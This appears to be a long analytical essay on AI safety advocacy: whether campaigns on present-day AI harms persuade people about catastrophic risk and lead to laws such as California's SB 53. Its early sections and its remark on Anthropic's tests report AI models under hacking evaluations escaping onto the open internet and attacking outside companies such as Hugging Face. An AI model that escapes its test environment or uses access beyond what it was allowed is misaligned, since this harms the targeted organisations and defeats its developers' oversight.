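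Industry warnings may sometimes work. In mid-September, after a new set of them, The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported a poll in which about two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk. But by then the news had also covered AI agents breaking into real systems for weeks, and a single poll can't separate the effect of the warnings from the effect of that coverage.

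### A real case in the middle

On 21 July, a week before the first focus groups, OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. In *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, written for the German broadcaster DW, Fatimah (2026) reported that the company had been testing its models' hacking skills with limited internet access, and that the models found their own way onto the open internet. More details came out during the first round of focus groups. A reporter for Fortune (2026) compared Hugging Face's 23-page report to a science-fiction novel.

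For the second round, Engagious replaced the three executives with a simple account of the attack and why it was worrying. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. The firm reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says that what had seemed like conjecture or fearmongering in July now seemed real. After hearing about present problems and future risks, conservatives were grudgingly willing to accept government regulation. Liberals liked the rules, but some doubted that companies would obey them or that the government could enforce them competently.

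Engagious had expected concern about current problems to give the speaker enough credibility to introduce catastrophic ones. It had not foreseen that listeners would also need an example of actual harm. Present-day harms did not persuade conservatives to take catastrophic risks seriously, even when famous executives vouched for the danger, but a real intermediate case apparently did.

A fairly simple explanation is that someone can be furious about lost jobs or a noisy data centre and still think it absurd that a machine would do something its makers had tried to prevent. Hearing about the attack on Hugging Face makes that idea seem less absurd, which hearing about more lost jobs and data centres does not, however much or little the attack proves about far more powerful systems. Listeners can also look up the attack, so they don't have to trust the speaker as much as they would with a warning.

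If that explanation is right, opening with present-day harms may not have helped. Both rounds included those harms, so the firm could not see how people would react to the attack without them. An advocate might do just as well by skipping jobs and data centres and starting with the attack. That would still be a bridging pitch, but it would open with the behaviour of an AI system, which is much closer to the future risks.

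Engagious does not give separate results for the three future problems, so it is also unclear which catastrophe people came to believe in. Two of the three involve humans misusing AI, and a listener could accept both and still doubt that AI would ever act against people by itself. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, said of the Quinnipiac University Poll that Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI threatening humans.

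### Other explanations for the change

The rounds differed in more than the incident. The July script argued that AI was making people dumber, which did poorly because users did not think it was happening to them. The August script said that AI was dehumanising, which scored much better. It also admitted that the danger sounded like something from Hollywood, and participants responded by mentioning *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *The Terminator* and particular episodes of *Star Trek*. Admitting that a claim sounds far-fetched may make people more willing to listen to it, which could explain some of the improvement.

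The news also changed. In early August, Transformer's *A secret AI framework won’t work* quoted Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman who wanted to ban superintelligence and called the situation an emergency. Coverage of the Hugging Face attack can't explain much, because most participants had missed it, but other stories may have made them more anxious.

Small groups make these problems worse. Mitchell notes that dial groups usually have fewer than 100 members, often chosen by loose criteria such as being undecided voters in Ohio. Engagious has not published the size of its groups. Suppose three of ten conservative men found catastrophe plausible in July, and seven of ten different conservative men did in August. Even if the new script made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that wide nearly one time in five.

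There was no control group either, and nobody heard the message in reverse order. The order matters because what people have just heard affects how they turn the dial. Mitchell cites research by John Baggaley, who warned that a weak passage can escape criticism when it follows popular ones. This is a problem for anyone trying to judge the argument about catastrophe on its merits, but a bridging speaker wants the popular opening to help the unpopular ending. A test of the reverse order would show how much the opening helps, and whether starting with catastrophe makes people less interested in the nearer harms.

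The only account of the results is the firm's own summary, which contains no dial scores, so readers cannot check what "sizable" means. The firm also judged messages it had revised itself. By the firm's own description, the optimistic script it tested as opposition contained many weak arguments, including a claim that AI would be an infinitely patient tutor for children, and a capable opponent would have chosen better ones. However, the firm reported that its original idea fell short, which it might have left out if it only wanted to make its work look good.

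An opponent could also challenge the use of the incident as evidence. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) pointed out that such operations become easier when developers remove the safeguards against them, as OpenAI had for this test. A listener who learns this only afterwards may feel tricked, so advocates would be wise to mention it themselves, though the story might then be less persuasive.

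### The experiment that is missing

As of early December 2026, no published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to hear about current and future harms separately, together and in both orders. Such an experiment would need at least five groups. Trippenbach and colleagues compared single themes, as did Social Change Lab's British trial. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* says that the United States has no representative study of which AI harms cause people to act.

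| Group | What people read | What a comparison with the bridging pitch would show |
|---|---|---|
| Near only | Present-day harms | Whether adding catastrophe helps or puts people off |
| Extinction only | The case that AI could kill everyone | Whether the present-day opening helps |
| Near then far | The bridging pitch | – |
| Far then near | The same material in reverse | Whether the order matters |
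| Control | A text unrelated to AI | Whether the pitch has any effect |

All the texts should be about the same length, or people might respond to the extra length instead of the extra argument. The researchers could pad the shorter ones with neutral material. They should also write many versions of each text. *Messaging strategies to inspire public support for the right to protest* (Ostarek, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) used more than 30 different texts for each of five ways of defending protest, so the result did not depend on one well-written paragraph.

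Two further groups would test Engagious's main finding. One would read about present-day harms, such as those from chatbots and lost jobs, then the Hugging Face attack, then catastrophe, while the other would read only about the attack and catastrophe. If both groups ended up equally convinced of the danger, starting with present-day harms would have had no effect on belief, though it might have other effects.

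The researchers would need to measure belief, support for policies and a real action separately. In the protest trial, texts about companies using the courts against protesters changed attitudes most. Texts showing that protest works changed attitudes least, but only they got more people to click through to a petition or a tool for contacting their MP.

General questions about policy would reveal little, since large majorities already agree. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, reported that about eight in ten Americans thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted the government to give priority to protecting workers. A better question would ask about a trade-off, such as halting more powerful systems even if the economy grew more slowly.

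To measure action, the study could offer two real petitions, one to protect children from chatbots and one to restrict superintelligence. Someone who reads the bridging pitch and signs only the chatbot petition has acted on the pitch's opening but not on its ending. If more people signed the superintelligence petition after reading the bridging pitch than after reading the extinction-only text, that would be good evidence that the present-day opening helps.

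Everyone should then answer the questions again a few weeks later. At Soares's Harvard talk, the share of people who were very or completely confident in their estimate of the risk rose from 17 to 28 per cent, but Kestin and Soares measured this at the event. Some of the increase may have faded by the following month. A bridging pitch might also become more persuasive over time, if people keep noticing the harms it began with.

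### How many people it would need

Suppose that 50 per cent of one group supports a policy and the researchers want to be able to detect a rise to 55 per cent in another. They use the usual 5 per cent threshold and want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real rise, which is called 80 per cent power. The number of people needed in each group is then:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.50 × 0.50 + 0.55 × 0.45] ÷ (0.55 − 0.50)²

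The figures 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5 per cent significance level and 80 per cent power. The square of their sum is 7.84. The part in square brackets, which reflects how much answers vary from person to person, is 0.4975, and the squared difference is 0.0025. The result is about 1,560 people per group, or 7,800 for the five groups.

The effect may be smaller than five points. In the trial by Ostarek and colleagues, the best message raised click-throughs by only two percentage points. Detecting a rise from 50 to 52 per cent would take about 9,800 people per group, because halving the effect quadruples the number needed. If the action were rarer to begin with, fewer people would be needed. Detecting a rise from 10 to 12 per cent would take about 3,800 per group.

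If 70 per cent of people return for the second survey, each group has to start with about 2,230 people, or roughly 11,150 in all. The three-country survey by Boffa and colleagues was slightly larger and also recorded signatures on Change.org petitions. But checking whether the pitch works five points better on liberals than on conservatives would take about four times as many people.

Social Change Lab budgeted $13,175 in its Manifund proposal to recruit about 1,600 participants, or roughly $8 each. At that price, the five groups would cost about $92,000 and the two extra groups about $37,000 more, not counting payments for the second survey. A team with less money should drop some groups and keep the rest large. With only 300 people in each group, it could reliably detect only rises of about 11 points or more, and few messages have an effect that big.

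## Whether campaigns on present harms lead to laws on catastrophic risk

In the policy version of the bridging pitch, a visible harm draws attention to AI, legislators respond, and the rules they write also limit dangers that few supporters of the rules were thinking about. This does not require anyone to change their mind about extinction. The evidence comes from laws and campaigns, so it can show whether action on present-day harms extends to catastrophic risk, but not whether a parent who campaigned over a chatbot ever came to worry about loss of control.

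Trippenbach and colleagues illustrate the steps with suicides linked to chatbots. The deaths attract attention, and people with other grievances about AI, such as lost jobs or misinformation, add to the pressure until politicians have good reason to act. Politicians might then require companies to test their systems before release, accept independent audits, disclose risks, pay for the damage they cause and not punish whistleblowers. Officials who enforce these rules learn how to judge a safety test and investigate an accident. They could later use these skills and powers on a system that might help terrorists make a bioweapon, or that its developer could not control.

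The researchers cite environmental policy as a precedent, where separate campaigns on air quality, biodiversity and energy merged into one agenda. The US Clean Air Act of 1970 shows more exactly how this can work. Congress passed it mainly to deal with smog and other local pollution, but defined pollutants so broadly that in 2007 the Supreme Court ruled that greenhouse gases counted. The court could not have extended the law this way if it had mentioned only soot. A later government can undo such an extension, as the Environmental Protection Agency did in 2026 when it revoked the finding behind its climate rules for vehicles.

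An AI law helps with catastrophic risk only if it covers dangers other than the one that prompted it. It also has to apply before release, because a system can do damage while its developer is still testing it, as the incidents at Anthropic and OpenAI showed. An age limit meets neither condition, since it keeps a 13-year-old away from a chatbot but the government learns nothing about what the model can do.

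Trippenbach and colleagues admit that campaigns may get no further than age restrictions, parental controls, content warnings and symbolic bans, which could pacify the public without making the government any better at overseeing AI. A campaign could also provoke companies into portraying concern about AI as a moral panic. The researchers therefore expect spillover only if campaigners deliberately present each harm as a sign that AI needs general oversight.

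### The growth of Britain's Online Safety Act

Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London, died in November 2017 after looking at large amounts of material about self-harm and suicide on social media. In early 2019 her father began to speak publicly about Instagram's part in her death, and that April the government proposed a regulator for online harms. A coroner concluded in 2022 that online content had contributed to her death, and Parliament passed the Online Safety Act the next year. The government was already working on internet safety before the case, having published a strategy a month before she died, but the case gave campaigners a way to talk about how companies design their services rather than what children choose to look at.

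The Act requires platforms to assess and reduce the risks on their services. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can demand information and fine a company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue. Ministers can add to the list of offences that platforms must treat as priorities, and Ofcom can expand its codes of practice, without the need for a new Act. More than half a million people had signed a petition to repeal the Act, and teenagers can get round its age checks with software that disguises their location. The government still kept the Act, and in 2026, after the scandal over Grok, it moved to extend the Act to more AI chatbots.

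This is good evidence that a law prompted by one harm can last and grow. However, the Act has grown only to cover more harms to internet users. Its duties apply to services that people use, so they would not have covered the models that attacked outside companies during Anthropic's tests. Ofcom's experience of investigating technology companies would be useful in regulating advanced AI, but Parliament would first have to give Ofcom different powers.

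Britain is a fair place to look for wider spillover, because it already had a strong law, an experienced regulator and a worried public. Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. Two years later Parliament had passed none, and the government had refused to back the ban on superintelligence that ControlAI's supporters wanted. So far, success on children's safety has not led to binding rules on these models, though they may still come, since almost six years passed between Molly Russell's death and the Online Safety Act.

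### Two California laws from one session

People can easily credit a harm with a law it did not cause. Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?* says that activists used the case of Robert Williams, whom Detroit police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition, to force cities such as San Francisco to ban the technology. But San Francisco passed its ban in 2019, before police arrested Williams in January 2020.

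It would be easy to make a similar mistake about California's 2025 session. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, which covers developers of the most powerful models, on 29 September, and SB 243, which covers companion chatbots, on 13 October. If the chatbot campaign had helped SB 53 pass, we would expect to find the same legislators, organisations or arguments behind both laws.

The two laws contain quite different versions of the tools that Trippenbach and colleagues hope for.

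| Tool | SB 243, on companion chatbots | SB 53, on the most powerful models |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | No requirement | Developers must publish a report on each new model, but the law sets no safety standard |
| Independent audits | In an earlier version only | No requirement |
| Incident reports | Yearly reports to the Office of Suicide Prevention | Reports to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or 24 hours if a threat is imminent |
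| Liability | Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| Whistleblowers | No protection | Protection against retaliation |

SB 243 mostly leaves enforcement to users who sue, so the state gains little experience of overseeing AI companies. The reports it does require go to a different office from those under SB 53, and expertise in one law would give an official little help with the other.

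The two bills also had different lead legislators. Steve Padilla and Josh Becker led SB 243, while Scott Wiener, who had earlier written the vetoed SB 1047, led SB 53. LegiScan's *CA SB243* (2025) lists seven sponsors for that bill, and Wiener is not among them. The three senators voted for one another's bills, but so did most of their colleagues. The Senate's final votes were 33 to 3 for SB 243 and, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), 29 to 8 for SB 53.

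Their arguments had little in common. Padilla campaigned with Megan Garcia, whose son Sewell Setzer had killed himself after forming a relationship with a chatbot. Padilla (2025) told Garcia's story in a letter to fellow legislators, and a California State Senate press release also cited the case of Adam Raine.

In the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), Wiener supported the bill by pointing out that Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 but set up a group of experts, whose June 2025 report found growing evidence of risks such as AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. SB 53 put several of the group's recommendations into law. It defines a catastrophe as an event that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Wiener's office also stressed that the bill made companies' existing promises binding. Someone could accept these arguments, which rest on expert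 advice and companies' own commitments, without having heard of Sewell Setzer.

There was more overlap among the organisations. Nearly 50 supported SB 53, a law on catastrophic risk. They included groups that fear extinction, but also labour unions, the Children's Advocacy Institute and Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children and technology. One of the bill's three sponsors was Encode, a youth organisation that had also worked on laws against child sexual abuse material. The support of groups known for defending children or workers is the best Californian evidence for the policy version, although signing a list of supporters requires little of an organisation.

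SB 53's supporters less clearly backed SB 243, the companion chatbot bill. The final list in the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 243* (2025) has only three supporters: a state psychiatrists' association, a youth council and the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, the only one that also backed SB 53. An earlier California Legislature analysis had also listed Common Sense Media and the state's paediatricians. According to Tech Policy Press' *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills*, several groups withdrew their support after legislators cut back the bill's protections. Common Sense Media preferred a stronger children's bill, which Newsom vetoed on the day he signed SB 243.

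The Assembly removed SB 243's requirement for independent audits, which was the part of the bill most likely to help with other dangers. The remaining measures included a protocol for users who mention suicide and a reminder to children every three hours that they are talking to a machine. Trippenbach and colleagues feared this kind of stall. The Assembly weakened the bill within weeks of the news about Raine, when public attention should have made legislators most willing to keep the stronger rules.

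Padilla's follow-up bill, SB 300, has the same limits. It would clarify when companies must treat a user as a child (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 300*, 2026). The Senate passed it 38 to 0. It would strengthen an existing protection but not extend it to other dangers.

This evidence suggests that the two laws came from separate campaigns that shared some supporters. The news about Raine may still have made Newsom keener to sign something on AI, but that would not show up in the votes or the official analyses. SB 53 does count against the claim by Trippenbach and colleagues that mobilisation over everyday harms is necessary. It passed mainly because of an expert report, without a mass movement, and with the support of Anthropic, one of the companies it regulates. Trippenbach and colleagues could fairly reply that the law is so mild because it passed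 in this way.

### Other states and the federal government

Laws on advanced AI have since spread to other states, but mostly by imitation. New York's governor brought the state's bill closer to SB 53 before signing it in December 2025. Illinois adopted its own law in July 2026, which requires yearly independent audits, unlike California's. Audits thus became law through a bill about catastrophic risk, after legislators had removed them from a bill about children.

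Free Systems' *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* used AI coding agents to collect the AI bills that state legislators had proposed or passed over three years. Most of the bills addressed specific near-term issues, especially child safety and schools, rather than catastrophic risk, and the bills about work were modest. If present-day harms regularly led to wider laws, more of these bills would probably go beyond the problem that prompted them.

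Two US senators, the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, have introduced bills on both present harms and catastrophic risk. In September 2025 Hawley chaired a hearing at which Raine's father and Garcia testified about chatbots. Less than two weeks later the two senators introduced a bill to make developers submit their most advanced systems to government testing, and in October they introduced another to ban AI companions for children. The hearing may have strengthened their case for regulating advanced AI, but it cannot have given them the idea, because they had proposed a licensing scheme for it in 2023, before either boy had died.

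Campaigns on present-day harms helped more clearly to block a law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposal that would for years have discouraged states from regulating AI. Leicht's *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* credits popular opposition that reached senators through figures such as the broadcaster Steve Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee. Their allies ranged from musicians in Nashville to people who feared extinction. If the proposal had survived, California would have found it much harder to pass or enforce SB 53, so people worried about harms to musicians and children helped to protect a later law on catastrophic risk.

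President Trump's response shows how a government can divide such a coalition. In a December 2025 order, he directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and told officials to draft a national law that would override state rules, except those on child safety. According to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*, his March 2026 plan made some concessions on child safety and electricity prices but still sought to pre-empt state regulation and speed up data centre construction. Under this plan, parents and residents could get much of what they had asked for, while laws like SB 53 would disappear. Success on present-day harms would then make rules on catastrophic risk less likely, because those rules would lose some of their defenders.

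### What data-centre campaigns have won

Campaigns against data centres have stopped some projects. By one count, local opposition held up more than $156 billion of planned construction in the United States in 2025. National politicians noticed the opposition. TIME (2026) described growing calls from both parties, and from Trump, for technology companies to pay their "fair share" of utility costs.

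Making companies pay for their own electricity does not address catastrophic risk, because they can still train any model they like. Developers need data centres to build more powerful systems, so a campaign that stops construction may slow them down, even if the campaigners care only about noise from a cooling plant. But blocking one site slows a developer only if it cannot build elsewhere.

A nationwide ban would avoid that problem, at least within the United States. Jacobin's *Stop the AI Build-Out, Start the Fight* (2026) argues that the public needs a ban as leverage because it has no other way to force companies to accept democratic control. Another Jacobin article, *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* (2026), calls the ban a tempting shortcut that would not create that control. The bill that Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced in March 2026 made some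 use of this leverage, since it would lift the ban once Congress passed other protections. Moderate Democrats rejected the bill within hours.

Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026), in *AI Data Centers and the Concentration of Wealth*, accept that residents have good reasons to object to data centres, but worry that attention to the buildings hides the companies' political and financial power. Their worry resembles the distraction hypothesis, except that one present-day harm draws attention away from another. The same problem complicates the bridging pitch, because a speaker who opens with a data centre has to move from a planning dispute to the whole industry's power before mentioning loss of control.

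### McCoy and Leicht on building a coalition

Alex McCoy and Anton Leicht disagree about what happens once such campaigns join forces. McCoy, who works on left-wing coalitions at Humans First, told Transformer that AI safety would never match the industry's money and influence by persuasion alone, and needed to draw on the money and influence of allies. One industry-backed political fund had reported raising more than $75 million. McCoy expects Congress to legislate on AI in any case, and thinks the organised groups that take part will decide what the law contains. He thinks concerns about jobs, children and data centres draw in those groups, unlike talk of extinction among rich men in San Francisco.

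Leicht grants that a broad coalition can attract people, but expects those who fear catastrophe to be its weakest members. In *Press Play To Continue*, he pictures the final bargaining over a pause in AI development. Groups worried about jobs, the environment or inequality have bigger constituencies and stronger lobbies, so when the coalition has to give something up, he expects it to give up the details that matter only for catastrophic risk. The coalition might win a pause without controls on exporting chips, or limits on releasing new models without limits on what companies do with them internally.

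In many areas of policy, a partial victory is still worth having. Even a weak limit on carbon emissions, for example, prevents some warming. Leicht thinks a pause on AI is different because it depends on an international treaty, which is the hardest part to achieve. If only the United States stopped, the chips, money and researchers would eventually move to a country where American voters had no influence. Politicians facing an election would accept the domestic victory and postpone the treaty.

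This is also why he does not regard the 99 to 1 vote as a model. People can vote against a law together for completely different reasons, but to write one they have to agree on what it should contain.

The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill is a partial answer to Leicht, because it drew on several present-day harms and included a measure against catastrophe. It would ban exports of advanced chips to countries without laws that protect humanity from "existential risks" and also protect workers and the environment, according to the official summary quoted by a commenter on *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses*. Leicht knew about the export controls and thought them inadequate, since supply chains can move. His prediction is also about what survives negotiation, and this bill has never reached that stage.

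Leicht would prefer to begin with transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, then build up independent assessors, and only then write targeted rules based on what the assessors find. *Seductive Salience* argues that once an issue becomes highly salient, policy on it depends more on the public mood about prices or big business than on the merits. Leicht would therefore keep rules for advanced AI out of public attention for as long as possible. He admits that this delays the public's say and that the delay troubles him.

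SB 53 resembles the first stage of Leicht's plan and shows a weakness in that plan. Legislators worked on the bill with experts and little public attention, but still gave up important details. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded that amendments cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, removed protections for contractors who blow the whistle, and made companies' assessments of models they use internally confidential. Leicht expects a mass movement to lead to concessions like these, but industry lobbyists can also win them without one.

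Leicht also fears that a movement would damage the credibility that experts have built up. Officials treated the opposition to the 2025 proposal as a sign of what voters felt. Leicht thinks that if they had known that wealthy funders had organised it, they would have dismissed it, along with the genuine support. Experts would also get the blame for whatever the most extreme campaigners did.

A recent case supports him on that last point. The Center for AI Safety hired John Sherman to direct its public engagement and parted with him about two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he said the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the companies' laboratories. Sherman said he regretted the language. But extinction campaigners can cause this problem without the involvement of people worried about jobs. The man police arrested after someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house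 in April 2026 had written about existential risk and had reportedly posted on PauseAI's public forum. PauseAI condemned the attack.

Movements also find it hard to change their demands, according to Leicht. Campaigners who had organised in 2023 to stop AI at the level of GPT-4 would now be asking for something unworkable. Road-safety campaigners can move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone can see whether deaths are falling, but nobody can observe a fall in the risk of extinction. A campaign on present-day harms can measure its progress more easily, by counting hospital admissions or layoffs. However, those numbers could improve while the risk of catastrophe rose, and the campaign's members would have no reason to notice.

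The weak point in McCoy's argument is the assumption that concern about jobs will mobilise large numbers of people. Battiston and colleagues tested competing political messages about AI's economic effects in several countries. The messages moved people's policy preferences in the expected direction, but made them less likely to take political action and reduced support for the more extreme petitions. Angry workers may still organise after losing their jobs, an experience that survey messages can't reproduce.

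The allies do not always stay together either. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* makes the same point as McCoy, that safety advocates are few and need allies. But it describes a Democratic primary in North Carolina in which Sanders backed the challenger, while a fund led by a prominent AI safety advocate backed Valerie Foushee, who narrowly won. In San Francisco, Wiener was running for Congress against Ocasio-Cortez's former chief of staff.

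Leicht still sees a place for work on present-day harms. He would like to see separate groups for young people, workers or artists, each with its own narrow cause, and gives Encode as a good example. *AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause* makes a similar distinction between the politics that the field cannot avoid, such as treaties and licensing, and opinions on immigration or housing, which damage its credibility with people who disagree. By that test, an advocate could defend work on a chatbot law that requires audits, but would struggle to defend it on one that requires only a reminder to take a break.

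### The complaint of being used

People who already work on present-day harms also see the coalition differently. Akshyae Singh, who runs a programme for people making videos about AI safety, told Transformer that growing up in India had made the field's neglect of poorer countries deeply frustrating, and asked how its members could know what other people feel. Transformer also quoted a complaint from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, that the dominant discussion of AI safety often favours "abstract future scenarios" over harms to marginalised people. Content moderators in Nairobi and women whose faces appear in sexual deepfakes are among those with the least say in that discussion.

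These people may reasonably suspect that advocates are using them if the same advocates long ignored them and now ask for their stories. Waging Nonviolence, for example, proposes that campaigners link wrongful arrests like Williams's to insiders' warnings about extinction. A man in Williams's position might want the police to stop using facial recognition. A law that makes developers report catastrophic risks would not help him, even if his story helped to pass it.

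The usual reply is that the same rules can serve both groups. An independent auditor could check whether a chatbot encourages suicide and whether the model behind it helps with bioweapons, and a whistleblower could report either problem. The children's organisations and unions that supported SB 53 evidently expected it to benefit them or their members.

The reply holds only for rules that both groups share and defend. None of SB 53's three sponsors was among the final supporters of SB 243, which had lost its audits. That does not prove the sponsors were indifferent, because children's organisations had also stopped supporting the weakened bill. But the bill would have been a good opportunity for people worried about catastrophe to show that the interest was mutual. It would be a fair test of the partnership to see which demand they would drop if a governor offered to sign only one.

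*AI safety needs a different kind of movement* recommends that advocates be open about their larger motive. It suggests that they go to town halls, unions and churches, treat people there as equals, and look for goals that both groups share for different reasons, such as preventing a few companies from gaining too much power. People who know the motive can decide whether the bargain is a good one and ask for something in return.

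### What turnout can show

Supporters of McCoy's view often compare the size of protests. The march outside Anthropic's office in March 2026 drew a couple of hundred people at most. Meanwhile, residents opposed to data centres crowded into a recreation centre in El Paso, Texas, and shouted down politicians in Festus, Missouri. In Pennsylvania, more than 1,800 people signed a petition against a single project, and the project then collapsed.

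The largest protest involving a group that campaigns on extinction risk is harder to classify. PauseAI marched through London on 28 February 2026 with Pull the Plug, which wants ordinary people to have a say over AI, and Mad Youth Organise, a mental-health campaign. Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026) put the crowd in the thousands, while another account reported about 300 people at PauseAI's protest that month. Many marchers were worried about nature or their livelihoods, so neither figure measures the appeal of warnings about extinction.

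A volunteer on the march described something close to a bridging pitch. When a passer-by asked about her biggest fears, she first thought of warfare and surveillance, but found them hard to explain to a stranger, so she began with the energy and water that data centres use. The passer-by, a lawyer, said he was worried about his own job because AI sometimes wrote better than he did. They agreed that society should discuss these things, but did not talk about catastrophe.

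Even with accurate figures, comparing turnout at planning meetings and at marches against superintelligence would give only weak evidence about which message is more persuasive. Someone who attends a planning meeting lives nearby, may lose money or sleep if the project goes ahead, and knows that councillors will vote on a particular evening. Someone who marches against superintelligence has to travel across a city to influence a company that has not promised to listen. The meeting might therefore draw more people even if both campaigns used equally persuasive leaflets.

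Selective news coverage exaggerates the difference further. More than 800 groups in 49 states have organised against data centres. If each held one meeting and only one in a hundred filled the hall, journalists would still have eight full halls to write about, and few would report on the rest. There have been far fewer protests about the risk of extinction from AI, so reporters cover the small ones too.

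A better comparison would keep the event the same and change the message. Before a council vote on a data centre, campaigners could randomly assign each street a leaflet about electricity bills, one about AI that nobody can control, or one that starts with the bills and then turns to uncontrollable AI. They could then count how many residents of each street came to the meeting, and ask them afterwards which laws they wanted.
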